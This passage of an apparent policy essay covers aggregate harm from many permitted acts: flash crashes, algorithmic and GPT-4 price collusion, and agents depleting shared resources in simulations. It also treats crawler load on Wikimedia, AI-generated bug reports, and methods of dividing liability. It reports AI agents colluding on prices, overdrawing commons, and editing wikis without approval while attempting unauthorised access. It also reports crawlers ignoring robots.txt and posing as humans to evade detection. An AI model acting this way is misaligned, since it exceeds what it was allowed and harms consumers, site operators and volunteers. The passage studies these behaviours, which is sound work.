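The limit on order size shows how hard it is to control a trader's total sales by controlling individual orders. E-mini orders were limited to 2,000 contracts each. That can stop a trader who types an extra zero, but the fund could still sell 75,000 contracts with 38 orders of the maximum size. The average trade that day was for about five contracts, far below the limit.

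Unlike most aggregation doctrines, a trading pause doesn't require the exchange to show that any sellers share an owner, a plan or an agreement. It depends on the price, which already reflects everyone's trades. During the five-second pause in 2010, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed none of them. It then reopened with an auction, which gathers waiting orders and finds one starting price. The pause gave slower investors time to return.

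In testimony about the crash, CME Group pointed out that the E-mini stopped falling when its trading paused, while shares, which had no such control, kept falling. The comparison is useful because the two had moved almost together until then. But it covers only one event, and it comes from the company that designed the pause.

American exchanges halted all share trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Critics of such halts worry about a magnet effect, in which people rush to sell before trading stops, bringing the halt closer. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy found signs of this, since prices fell faster as they approached the 7 per cent drop that triggers a halt. It also quotes the New York Stock Exchange as saying that on three of the four days the market stayed near that level for most of the day after the halt. On the other day, 16 March, it later fell almost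 twice as far.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared detailed trading records and found that the March 2020 trading halts had both drawbacks and benefits. Immediately after trading resumed, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. However, investors traded more and bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The World Federation of Exchanges, which represents exchanges, likewise found that selling pressure eased after the halts.

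The evidence that halts help is encouraging but not conclusive, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without one. Halts also haven't made sudden crashes impossible. Kirilenko and colleagues note that a similar disturbance occurred in the market for US government bonds in October 2014, and suggest that such events may be part of a "new normal".

### High prices without an agreement

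Pricing software can harm people without causing the sudden price movements that trigger a trading pause. If two shops' programs each learn that undercutting the other leads to a price war, both may keep prices high, and customers pay more every day.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn this without instructions to cooperate. In a simulated market, each program repeatedly chose one of 15 prices, saw its profit and gradually came to favour prices that had paid well. The programs could remember the last round's prices but could not send messages. The researchers measured success as

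(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so 0 means full competition and 1 means that the sellers earn as much as a single monopolist would. With two sellers, the programs averaged 0.85 in the main experiment. If competition would give each seller a profit of 100 and monopoly 150, that is about 142. The score fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

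The programs had also learned a response that worked like a threat. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then returned to high prices over several rounds. This made undercutting unprofitable. But learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market where little changed, and a real shop would lose a great deal of money while its program experimented.

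Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available around 2017. No public list showed which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its prices, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. Stations with local competitors increased their margins by about 9 per cent on average after apparently adopting the software, while stations without competitors did not. Where two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted it, but rose by 28 per cent if both did.

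The increase came about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits the idea that the programs needed time to learn. A tool that merely forecast demand better should also have helped stations without competitors. The evidence is weaker because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software and couldn't see how it worked.

Language models may need far less time to reach high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 set prices for two competing sellers in a similar simulated market. Prices settled well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. They were higher when the instructions said not to do anything that undermined profitability than when they mentioned that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. Neither version told the models to cooperate, but the models' written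 plans often mentioned avoiding a price war.

Either instruction would be a normal one for a shopkeeper to give GPT-4. The experiment simulated only a few sellers, so it can't show how often this happens in real shops. But it weakens the objection that programs need an unrealistically long time to learn.

### Why competition law struggles, and what the states changed

American law forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law forbids agreements and "concerted practices" between companies. But a petrol station may lawfully match the price displayed by a rival across the road. Courts have good reason to allow this, because a rule against reacting to competitors would forbid much of competition. If two programs learn to keep prices high by observing only public prices, there may be no message or promise for a prosecutor to find.

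Authorities have more grounds to act when competitors get their pricing software from the same supplier. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued it, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords to help them all charge more. RealPage denied wrongdoing. Under a settlement that the department proposed in November 2025, the software may not use competitors' confidential data to set current rents, and RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old.

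This case depends on an exchange of private information, so the settlement would not stop landlords from using software that relied only on advertised rents. State legislators have gone somewhat further. A California law in force since January 2026 covers "common pricing algorithms", methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids using one as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt its recommendations, and makes it easier to bring a case to court. New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to rented homes. If landlords knowingly or recklessly set rents with software that coordinates them, the law treats this as an unlawful agreement.

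These laws create a new kind of aggregation doctrine, in which shared software helps to connect the acts of people who may never have spoken. New York's law goes further because using the software can itself count as the agreement. In California, two shops whose chatbots read each other's prices might well be using a common pricing algorithm, but a court would still need to find a conspiracy or coercion. Neither law covers the simulated sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study if each seller develops its own program and no one coordinates them.

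### Many firms, similar models

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, raised a different concern about shared models in April 2025. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way under stress. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring such risks and often lacked the data to do so. Both were describing a possibility rather than a crash that AI models had already caused.

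Suppose 100 funds each use a copy of the same model, and every copy sells 750 E-mini contracts in the same 20 minutes. Together they would sell 75,000 contracts, as many as the sale that helped to set off the flash crash of 2010, though each sale would be well within the limit for one order. A supervisor who examined any one fund would find a sensible hedge. A trading pause would still work, however, because the exchange would see the same fall in price.

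This makes finance the best example so far of rules that respond to a combined effect without blaming any contributor. The rules' success depends on conditions that few other activities meet. All E-mini trades pass through one exchange, whose computers can stop them instantly. A short delay does little harm, and the exchange can cancel absurd trades afterwards. Pausing work at the hypothetical public office for five seconds would achieve nothing, because the households would still need their appeals decided, and the queue would grow if the pause lasted five weeks.

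A central record is not enough either. German petrol stations must report each price change to a national authority almost immediately, but margins still rose. Nobody knows exactly what a litre of petrol should cost, whereas an exchange can safely treat a 5 per cent fall in a few minutes as a warning. Even on exchanges, the controls mostly limit how fast prices move, not how much people sell. In 2010, the fund sold all 75,000 of its contracts, more than half of them after the pause began.

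## Do AI systems exhaust shared resources through permitted use?

Share prices mostly recovered within half an hour during the 2010 crash, but an overfished bay can stay empty for years. Lasting damage of that kind would be strong evidence for the aggregation objection. How likely it is depends on how AI agents behave when they share a resource, which researchers have studied mainly in simulations. Evidence on whether it is already happening comes from website operators, volunteer programmers and energy statistics.

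### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that tests whether groups of language models can manage a shared resource. In its fishing version, five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, the lake collapses permanently. A group succeeds if the fish last 12 months.

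The five agents can take ten tons each every month forever. Suppose each takes 12 a month instead, which no rule forbids. In the first month they leave 40 of the lake's 100 tons, which double to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20 tons, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons from a lake that holds 40.

GovSim also has versions with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, which follow the same arithmetic. Across all three versions, the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full year in 53 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47 per cent and GPT-4-turbo at 40 per cent. Most models never succeeded, and the smaller ones usually exhausted the resource in the first month. When a greedy newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents, their success rate fell to 33 per cent.

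Piatti and colleagues then gave each agent a version of the philosophers' question "What if everybody does that?" by adding to its memory that if everyone took more than a certain amount, there would be less next month. On average, the resource lasted four months longer. But this addition also gave the agents the sustainable amount, and models that were better at calculating that amount had already done better without help. So the improvement may come as much from knowing the amount as from moral reasoning. The result is still encouraging for policy-level choice, at least where a developer can tell its agents the limit.

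### Newer models and more reasoning

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Four copies of the same model each managed an electricity user with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. Each copy could store energy privately, add to a shared reserve, draw from it or cut its user's demand. The copies could not communicate, and their instructions were to keep their own supply running, with no mention of preserving the reserve.

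All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its maximum renewal rate, but overdrew it when demand was 10 or 20 per cent higher. At 20 per cent, the average reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, and the agents later depended more on backup energy. The researchers calculated that even purely selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before, so the agents were short-sighted as well as selfish, and they harmed themselves. The result fits the aggregation objection well because no single withdrawal did serious damage. However, two of the three models are small, cheap versions.

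Language models sometimes cooperate less when they reason more. In a public goods game, players can keep their money or put it into a pot that grows and is then divided equally. If four players share a pot that doubles, someone who puts in €10 gets only €5 back, although the group gains €10. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o cooperated less in a one-round version when it reasoned step by step or reconsidered its answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also concludes that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games.

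These results are compatible with GovSim, where the better reasoners did better. In a one-round game, keeping the money is best for the player, and careful reasoning leads to that answer. When a lake has to last a year, overfishing also hurts whoever overfishes. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences managed a shared resource better than short-sighted ones. But an AI instance that downloads one archive and then stops running won't need the resource again, so it is more like the player in the one-round game.

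A simulation with four or five agents can show that copies of a model following ordinary instructions may ruin something they all need, but not how often this happens elsewhere. GovSim's agents know how fast the fish breed and how many others are fishing, which makes restraint easier than it would be on the internet, but no owner, price or law limits their catch. Larger groups may also behave differently, and researchers have begun to study them, as in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that respect a shared resource quickly lose out to those that don't, a problem that GovSim's greedy newcomer illustrates on a small scale.

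### Crawlers on Wikipedia and open-source sites

AI companies collect text and images with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. The Wikimedia Foundation runs Wikipedia and Wikimedia Commons, an archive of 144 million images, videos and other files. *How Crawlers Impact the Operations of the Wikimedia Projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that bandwidth used to download such files had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of crawlers gathering images for AI models.

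Crawlers also cost more to serve per page than people do. Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* explains that regional centres can often meet human readers' requests from stored copies, while crawlers' requests more often go to the main data centres. As a result, bots account for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the most expensive traffic, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025). Per page view, bots cause roughly three and a half times as much expensive traffic as people do.

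Wikimedia's open licences let anyone copy its content, but some crawlers break other rules. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* describes bots that imitated human visitors to avoid detection, including a surge of apparent readers from Brazil in May 2025. Many websites also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that crawlers should not visit. Drew DeVault, who founded the code-hosting service SourceHut, complained in 2025 that AI crawlers ignored this file and that fending them off took between a fifth and all of his working time each week. That is one person's estimate, but bandwidth figures don't include this kind of lost time. Whether ignoring robots.txt is illegal depends on the country and the site's terms, so a law-following agent might not always have to obey it.

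The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) attributes several kinds of unauthorised activity to OpenAI's agents. They edited wikis without the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots, and tried unsuccessfully to break into a note-taking tool. Requesting public data is normally allowed, but the agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one service in May.

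### Bug reports to curl

Volunteers' attention is a shared resource too. In April 2019, the developers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, began paying for reports of security flaws. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* reports that the project had received seven submissions within 16 hours and 20 since the start of the year. If each report takes three hours to disprove, 20 of them take up 60 hours of volunteers' time, a load that a large company could handle easily. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, described a "serious mental toll" in a post quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*.

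He had tried milder measures first. According to LWN, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked to some degree.

The project had invited people to send reports, so sending one broke no rule. Inventing a flaw to collect a reward is dishonest and could be fraud, and according to the notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the rewards encouraged reports "in bad faith". But a report from someone who honestly believes a chatbot's false alarm wastes just as much of a volunteer's time. A complete ban on AI would also have shut out useful reports. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections.

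### Electricity

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI*. The agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the 2025 figure at 485 TWh, up 17 per cent. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) notes that S&P Global's estimates are about 60 per cent higher, partly because they include cryptocurrency mining.

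AI probably accounts for most of the recent growth in data centres' electricity use. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, 50% more than in 2024. They accounted for roughly 52 of the 70 additional TWh, or about three quarters. AI's share is approximate because other data centres also run some AI.

Ordinary chatbot queries account for very little of the electricity that AI-focused data centres use. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie assumes ten billion queries a day at a generous one watt-hour each. That comes to 3.65 TWh a year, about 2 per cent of what these centres consumed. Companies don't publish a breakdown of the rest.

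Data centres use about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, but more than 20 per cent of Ireland's and more than a quarter of Virginia's, so the strain on supply is mostly local. A data centre can open within two to three years, while power lines and power stations usually take longer. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the number of proposed projects is straining planning systems and delaying grid connections.

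Connecting a data centre to the grid requires permission, unlike most things AI agents do, so officials can add up the total demand before approving another data centre. However, developers often request larger connections than they need at first. In the United States, some also plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity from gas on site.

*Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) compares US states, EU countries and parts of Asia between 2019 and 2024 and finds that growth in electricity demand did not necessarily come with higher prices. New customers can help pay a grid's fixed costs when it has spare capacity, but they may require expensive new investment when supply is already tight.

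### What protection costs ordinary users

readprocessor warns in *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable* that tools for blocking crawlers may also stop legitimate visitors. Limiting how fast each user can request data is less drastic. Tweed (2026), in *New global API rate limits*, announced such limits for Wikimedia's APIs, which other programs use to request its data. But people who maintain useful tools may have to adapt them to the limits, as a request in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* shows. A crawler can also evade a per-user limit by spreading its requests across many addresses.

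Charging heavy users keeps the resource open to everyone else. Wikimedia already sells companies faster, more reliable access to its free content, and the IEA suggests electricity tariffs that allocate the cost of grid upgrades fairly. Charging works better for electricity because a data centre can't easily hide how much it uses, whereas a crawler can avoid charges by posing as a human reader.

Closing a programme or a site harms honest users most. Curl still accepts reports of flaws but no longer rewards careful researchers for them. If Wikipedia required everyone to log in, it could keep out many crawlers, but it would also lose casual readers, some of whom later become editors.

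### Depletion or higher cost

Most of this evidence shows higher costs or congestion rather than depletion. Wikimedia can buy more servers, and a utility can build another power line. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of agents using up a shared pool of credits for an online service, but the pool refills the next day. Depletion is worse because it reduces a resource's ability to renew itself, so the resource stays smaller even after people use it less.

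Wikipedia's resource most at risk of depletion is its supply of volunteers. Wikimedia Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) argues that search summaries and AI assistants give people Wikipedia's information without a visit, so fewer people become editors or donors. Human page views were 8 per cent lower between March and August 2025 than a year earlier, though the Foundation acknowledges that changes in how it identifies bots make the exact decline in readers uncertain. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a study's estimate that Google's AI summaries reduced visits from search by about 5 per cent, but Google disputes the measure. Neither figure measures the number of editors.

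Suppose a small Wikipedia has 1,000 editors, a tenth of them leave each year, and 100 readers replace them. If 8 per cent fewer readers means 8 per cent fewer recruits, 92 people join each year and the number of editors gradually falls to 920 and then levels off. The decline would be more serious if having fewer editors made the articles worse, which would drive away more readers and reduce recruitment again.

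To detect depletion, the Wikimedia Foundation could track how many new editors stay for more than a year and how long errors go uncorrected, then compare Wikipedia editions in languages that AI summaries reached at different times. Curl's developers could record the hours they spend per genuine flaw found and whether experienced volunteers leave. A grid operator could measure spare capacity at peak times and how long new homes wait for a connection. If these measures recovered soon after the pressure eased, the problem would have been congestion rather than depletion. If Wikipedia kept losing editors long after crawler traffic had fallen, cheaper servers would not help, and the Foundation would need another way to recruit editors.

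## Can a total be traced back to those who caused it?

Wikimedia can measure the extra traffic on its servers, but to charge a company for it, Wikimedia has to know whose crawlers caused it. Regulators and courts face the same difficulty when the law limits a total. A regulator enforcing a cap has to count each act against someone's allowance, and a court making one contributor pay has to work out that contributor's share. Climate scientists have done the most to calculate such shares, even though greenhouse gases from every source mix in the same air.

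### The climate without one company

Source attribution means estimating what share of a harm came from one contributor. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated how much the world lost between 1991 and 2020 from extreme heat linked to 111 fossil fuel companies. For Chevron, the calculation went as follows:

1. They took Chevron's yearly emissions from a database based on companies' production records. The figures include the gases that customers release when they burn the fuel.
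2. They ran a simple climate model with all human emissions, then again without Chevron's carbon dioxide and methane. Without them, the world was about 0.025 °C cooler in 2020.
3. They used 80 simulations from more detailed climate models to convert that difference into a change in the five hottest days of the year in each region.
4. They converted the extra heat into lost income, using past data on hot days and economic growth. One extra degree on those days costs tropical regions more than one percentage point of growth and temperate regions much less. They also allowed for economies recovering within a few years.
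5. They subtracted the losses in the world without Chevron's emissions from the losses in the world with them.

Callahan and Mankin estimated $1.98 trillion for Chevron. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values to measure the uncertainty, and 90 per cent of the results lay between $0.79 trillion and $3.57 trillion. For all 111 companies together, they estimated $28 trillion, with a range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion.

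The estimates are less certain for single events, a problem for claimants, who often sue over one heatwave. The estimate of Chevron's share of the losses from the French heatwave of 2003 is about $3 billion, with a range of $0.05 billion to $7.05 billion. The range for the Russian heatwave of 2010 includes a small gain.

The losses attributed to a company also depend heavily on the start date. A company responsible for 5 per cent of emissions since 1850 would have caused $4.2 trillion of losses. If a court counted only emissions after 1977, when ExxonMobil's scientists first correctly predicted global warming, the figure would be $3.3 trillion. It would be $2.5 trillion if the court started in 1990. Callahan and Mankin leave this choice to the courts, since it depends on when a company should have known about the danger.

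A more basic criticism is that the calculation removes Chevron's emissions but leaves everything else unchanged. If Chevron had never drilled for oil, its competitors would probably have sold more, as the Dutch appeal judges thought Shell's competitors would. Callahan and Mankin did not model this, so their figure estimates the damage from Chevron's emissions, not how much better off the world would be if the company had never existed. They also leave out the benefits of the energy, arguing that a drug's benefits don't excuse a manufacturer who hides its side effects, but that argument doesn't apply to a contributor who hid nothing.

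### Heatwaves that were almost impossible before

Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, estimated how much hotter and more likely heatwaves had become, rather than what they cost. They analysed 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and the emissions of 180 fossil fuel and cement producers. Those emissions accounted for 0.67 °C of the 1.30 °C of warming by 2023 and about half of the increase in the heatwaves' intensity. Sadai (2025) used another climate model and found a consistent result, attributing 37 to 58 per cent of present warming to 122 such producers.

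Even the smallest producer, Elgaugol, made 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely than before industrialisation. Carbon Brief's *Study links worlds top oil and gas firms to 200 more intense* puts the figure for Saudi Aramco at 51, but adds that the company's emissions made the 213 heatwaves only 0.04 °C hotter on average.

Such large multiples are easy to misread. Suppose a heatwave had a one in a billion chance of happening in any year before industrialisation and has a one in ten chance today. If one producer's emissions added one in 100,000 to that chance, they made the heatwave about 10,000 times more likely than before industrialisation. But they account for only 0.01 per cent of today's chance, which is the more useful figure for dividing the cost of the damage among producers.

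The multiples are also very uncertain because there are few past examples of such extreme heat. Scientific American reports that ExxonMobil's emissions made the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest over 10,000 times more likely on the central estimate, but only 19 per cent more likely at the lower bound.

The underlying data have gaps too. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain notes that the emissions figures are estimates. Burning fossil fuels also releases particles that cool the air, offsetting about a tenth of the industry's warming. Quilcaille and colleagues could not assign this effect to particular companies. Only nine of the 226 heatwaves in their original list were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. Callahan and Mankin found the largest losses in the tropics, so the records may be poorest for many of the people with the strongest claims.

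### The order in which contributors are removed

Quilcaille and colleagues calculated each producer's effect both by removing that producer from the present world and by adding it to a world without any of the 180 producers. The two results differed because the effect of a little more warming depends on how warm the world already is, so they used the average.

The method used can change a bill considerably. In the earlier example of a lawsuit against an AI developer, the public office could handle 50,000 extra requests but received 300,000, and it spent €10 million, or €40 per request, clearing the backlog of 250,000. Suppose Company A's assistants wrote 120,000 of the extra requests and Company B's wrote the other 180,000.

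| Method | Company A pays | Company B pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one company from the full total | €4.8 million | €7.2 million | €12 million |
| Add one company to an office without either | €2.8 million | €5.2 million | €8 million |
| Average of these two methods | €3.8 million | €6.2 million | €10 million |
| Share of all extra requests | €4 million | €6 million | €10 million |

Without A's 120,000 requests, the backlog would be 120,000 smaller, because B's requests alone would use up the spare capacity. If only A had sent extra requests, 50,000 would have fit within that capacity and 70,000 would have joined the backlog. Billing each company for the backlog that would disappear without its requests would therefore collect €2 million more than the office spent.

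The average gives the right total here, but it doesn't always do so with more than two companies. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, always gives the right total. It assigns each contributor the harm it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

*Methane and the Warming Blame Game* (Wheatley, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide global warming among groups of countries. Removing one group at a time left about 3 per cent of the warming unassigned and underestimated the warming from methane by about 20 per cent. This is the opposite of the error at the office, because each extra tonne of methane traps less heat than the one before. Removal worked well for carbon dioxide, so for most oil companies the error is probably small compared with the other uncertainties. It is larger for countries such as New Zealand and Uruguay, where methane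 causes most of the warming.

Shapley values take a lot of computing because each new contributor doubles the number of combinations. Wheatley's calculation for 15 groups took 154 hours, and treating 111 companies separately would require more than 10³³ combinations. Wheatley also argues that physics alone can't settle how to divide the warming, and that at best we can find a method that reasonable parties would accept. A court or legislature would therefore have to choose a method before anyone could calculate what each company owes.

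### When no single contribution was necessary

Callahan and Mankin present their calculation as a form of the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works for harm that varies in amount. Without Chevron's emissions, the world would still have had heatwaves, but it would have lost about $2 trillion less.

The test fails when more people contribute to a single harmful event than were needed to cause it. In the earlier bank run, 6,000 withdrawals would have been enough to make the bank fail, but all 10,000 customers withdrew, so under this test nobody caused the failure.

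Legal theorists have proposed a different test, known as the *necessary element of a sufficient set*, which Richard Wright developed in the 1980s from the work of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. An act is a cause if it belongs to some set of things that actually happened and that together were enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without that act. One customer's withdrawal and any 5,999 of the others are together enough to sink the bank, and 5,999 withdrawals are not, so hers was a cause. The same is true of every other customer's withdrawal.

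This describes what happened more accurately, but it counts all 10,000 customers as causes and doesn't rank them. A court would still need a reason to hold any of them responsible, and a way to divide the loss. The judges in Lliuya's case against RWE limited liability to significant contributors. That limit would exclude every customer of this bank, but it might not exclude the developer of the agent they all used.

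### Market-share liability

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California faced a different gap in the evidence. Judith Sindell developed tumours that she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES over the years, many of them from the same formula, and by the time she sued, she couldn't identify the maker of her mother's pills.

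The court let her sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would have to pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. Suppose the damages are $1 million and she sues three companies with 40, 30 and 20 per cent of the market. The smallest proves that it began selling DES only after she was born, so it pays nothing. The others owe $400,000 and $300,000. In a later case, the same court confirmed that each company owes only its own share, so she would bear the remaining $300,000 herself.

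The rule gives rough justice in a single case but is fairly accurate over many cases. A company that made 40 per cent of the pills probably caused about 40 per cent of the injuries, even though nobody knows which ones.

Market-share liability suits AI agents less well than it suits drugs like DES. One company's pills caused Sindell's alleged injury, but there was no record of which company, whereas at the public office every developer's assistants lengthened the same queue. Market share may also be a poor measure of each developer's contribution. DES pills were interchangeable, but a developer with 40 per cent of all chatbot users might account for only 10 per cent of the tax appeals if most of its users are programmers. Sindell also accused the companies of selling an unsafe drug without proper tests or warnings, but helping with a justified appeal is not a wrong. Callahan and Mankin add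 that some courts have limited the use of market-share liability even for ordinary products.

### What better records can fix

Some harm by AI agents is hard to trace because records are missing. At the public office, developers' usage logs could supply much of the missing information.

In other cases the record is complete, but nobody knows which step caused the harm. Suppose one agent at a company orders goods, another checks the invoice and a third pays €1 million into the wrong account. Investigators could rerun the sequence, changing one step at a time, to see which change prevents the mistake. They would have to repeat each run many times, because an agent may respond differently to the same prompt, as Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*.

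Researchers have begun to formalise this approach. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the risk of an extreme event among the agents' individual actions. An action that never changes the risk gets a share of zero, and the shares add up to the whole risk. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines a similar degree of responsibility for each agent. These methods depend on knowing what would have happened without a given action, which researchers can find out by rerunning a simulation, but they cannot rerun a real event such as a bank run.

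Even perfect records would not solve the problem of diffuse causation, in which many reasonable acts together produce a harm and none of them is decisive. A bank's log can list all 10,000 withdrawals to the second, but no single withdrawal is to blame. This was partly true of the 2010 flash crash. Researchers had a record of every E-mini trade, but the records alone could not settle how much of the blame belonged to the fund, the high-frequency traders or Sarao. A court still needs records to calculate each party's share once it has decided how to divide the harm.

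Good records are also harder to get outside a single organisation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems that one organisation runs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The company that paid the wrong account can log everything its agents do. The households' agents operate in an open environment, where each developer has at most its own part of the record.

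### One actor or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people use 1,000 copies of one model. A regulator could count 1,000 actors or one, and which count is best depends on what the rule is for.

If the public office allows two requests per applicant, it should count people as the applicants. Counting each copy would let a user get a higher allowance by starting more copies, while counting the model as a single applicant would make all 1,000 users share two requests. But a bank supervisor who wants to know how many customers might leave at once should treat identical copies almost as a single decision-maker, because they may all react alike, though the customers would keep their separate rights to their savings.

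AI systems cannot be sued, so counting copies does not settle who should pay. In *Operational Agency* (2026), Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent starts several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave only a general, apparently lawful instruction, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool.

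Mukherjee and Chang want courts to examine what the agent was pursuing, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, as evidence about the people behind it. A court would then map how the developer, the company that adapted the model, the company that deployed it and the user each influenced the result. This approach could work well in their example, because copying protected material can be unlawful. It would help less with the queue at the public office, where a complete map might show that everyone behaved properly.

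American law already offers several grounds for liability. Gabison and Xian explain that a provider can be liable for a defective product, while the person or company using an agent can be liable for choosing it carelessly, failing to supervise it or, in some circumstances, simply for what the agent did. They also discuss the principle that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. For the queue, that is unlikely to be a household, which can't see how many requests others are sending. The developer can see how many requests its own assistants are sending and could spread them out. However, an assistant that correctly files a justified appeal is neither defective nor badly supervised, so none of these grounds clearly makes the developer liable.

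Gabison and Xian suggest that providers and users could divide liability by contract once the law is clear. Such a contract would settle who pays if someone sues them, but it wouldn't protect the office, which is not a party to it.

### Identifiers and privacy

The IDs that O'Keefe and colleagues propose for law-following agents could also help with tracing. An office could require every automated request to carry a code identifying the developer, the company that deployed the agent and the person it acts for. It could then count requests by developer, company or person, depending on the rule. Common standards for such codes do not yet exist, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

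Tracing could seriously harm privacy. If a person's agent used the same code everywhere, anyone with access to the records could learn that she had appealed against an eviction, asked a clinic about a pregnancy and moved her savings in the same week. People might stop using an assistant for the matters where they most need help.

But tracing aggregate harm often requires much less information. To divide the cost of the backlog, the office needs to know only that Company A's assistants wrote 120,000 requests, not which households sent them. Developers could report daily totals, and an auditor could check a sample, since a company that pays by the request has a reason to underreport. A limit per household does require the office to recognise when requests come from the same household. But each household could have a different code at each office, so that the tax office and the housing court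 could not combine their records without a judge's permission.

Identifying the person behind an agent matters more when someone may be splitting one plan into many small acts, as in structuring. An investigator then needs to know whether one person was behind twelve deposits, which daily totals would not show.

Neither codes nor totals would cover everything. A person can run a model on her own computer, remove any code it adds and send the letter by post. If most people keep using the large commercial services, a regulator could still estimate most of the total. But strict identification rules would give people who value their privacy a reason to leave those services, and the records would then be less complete.
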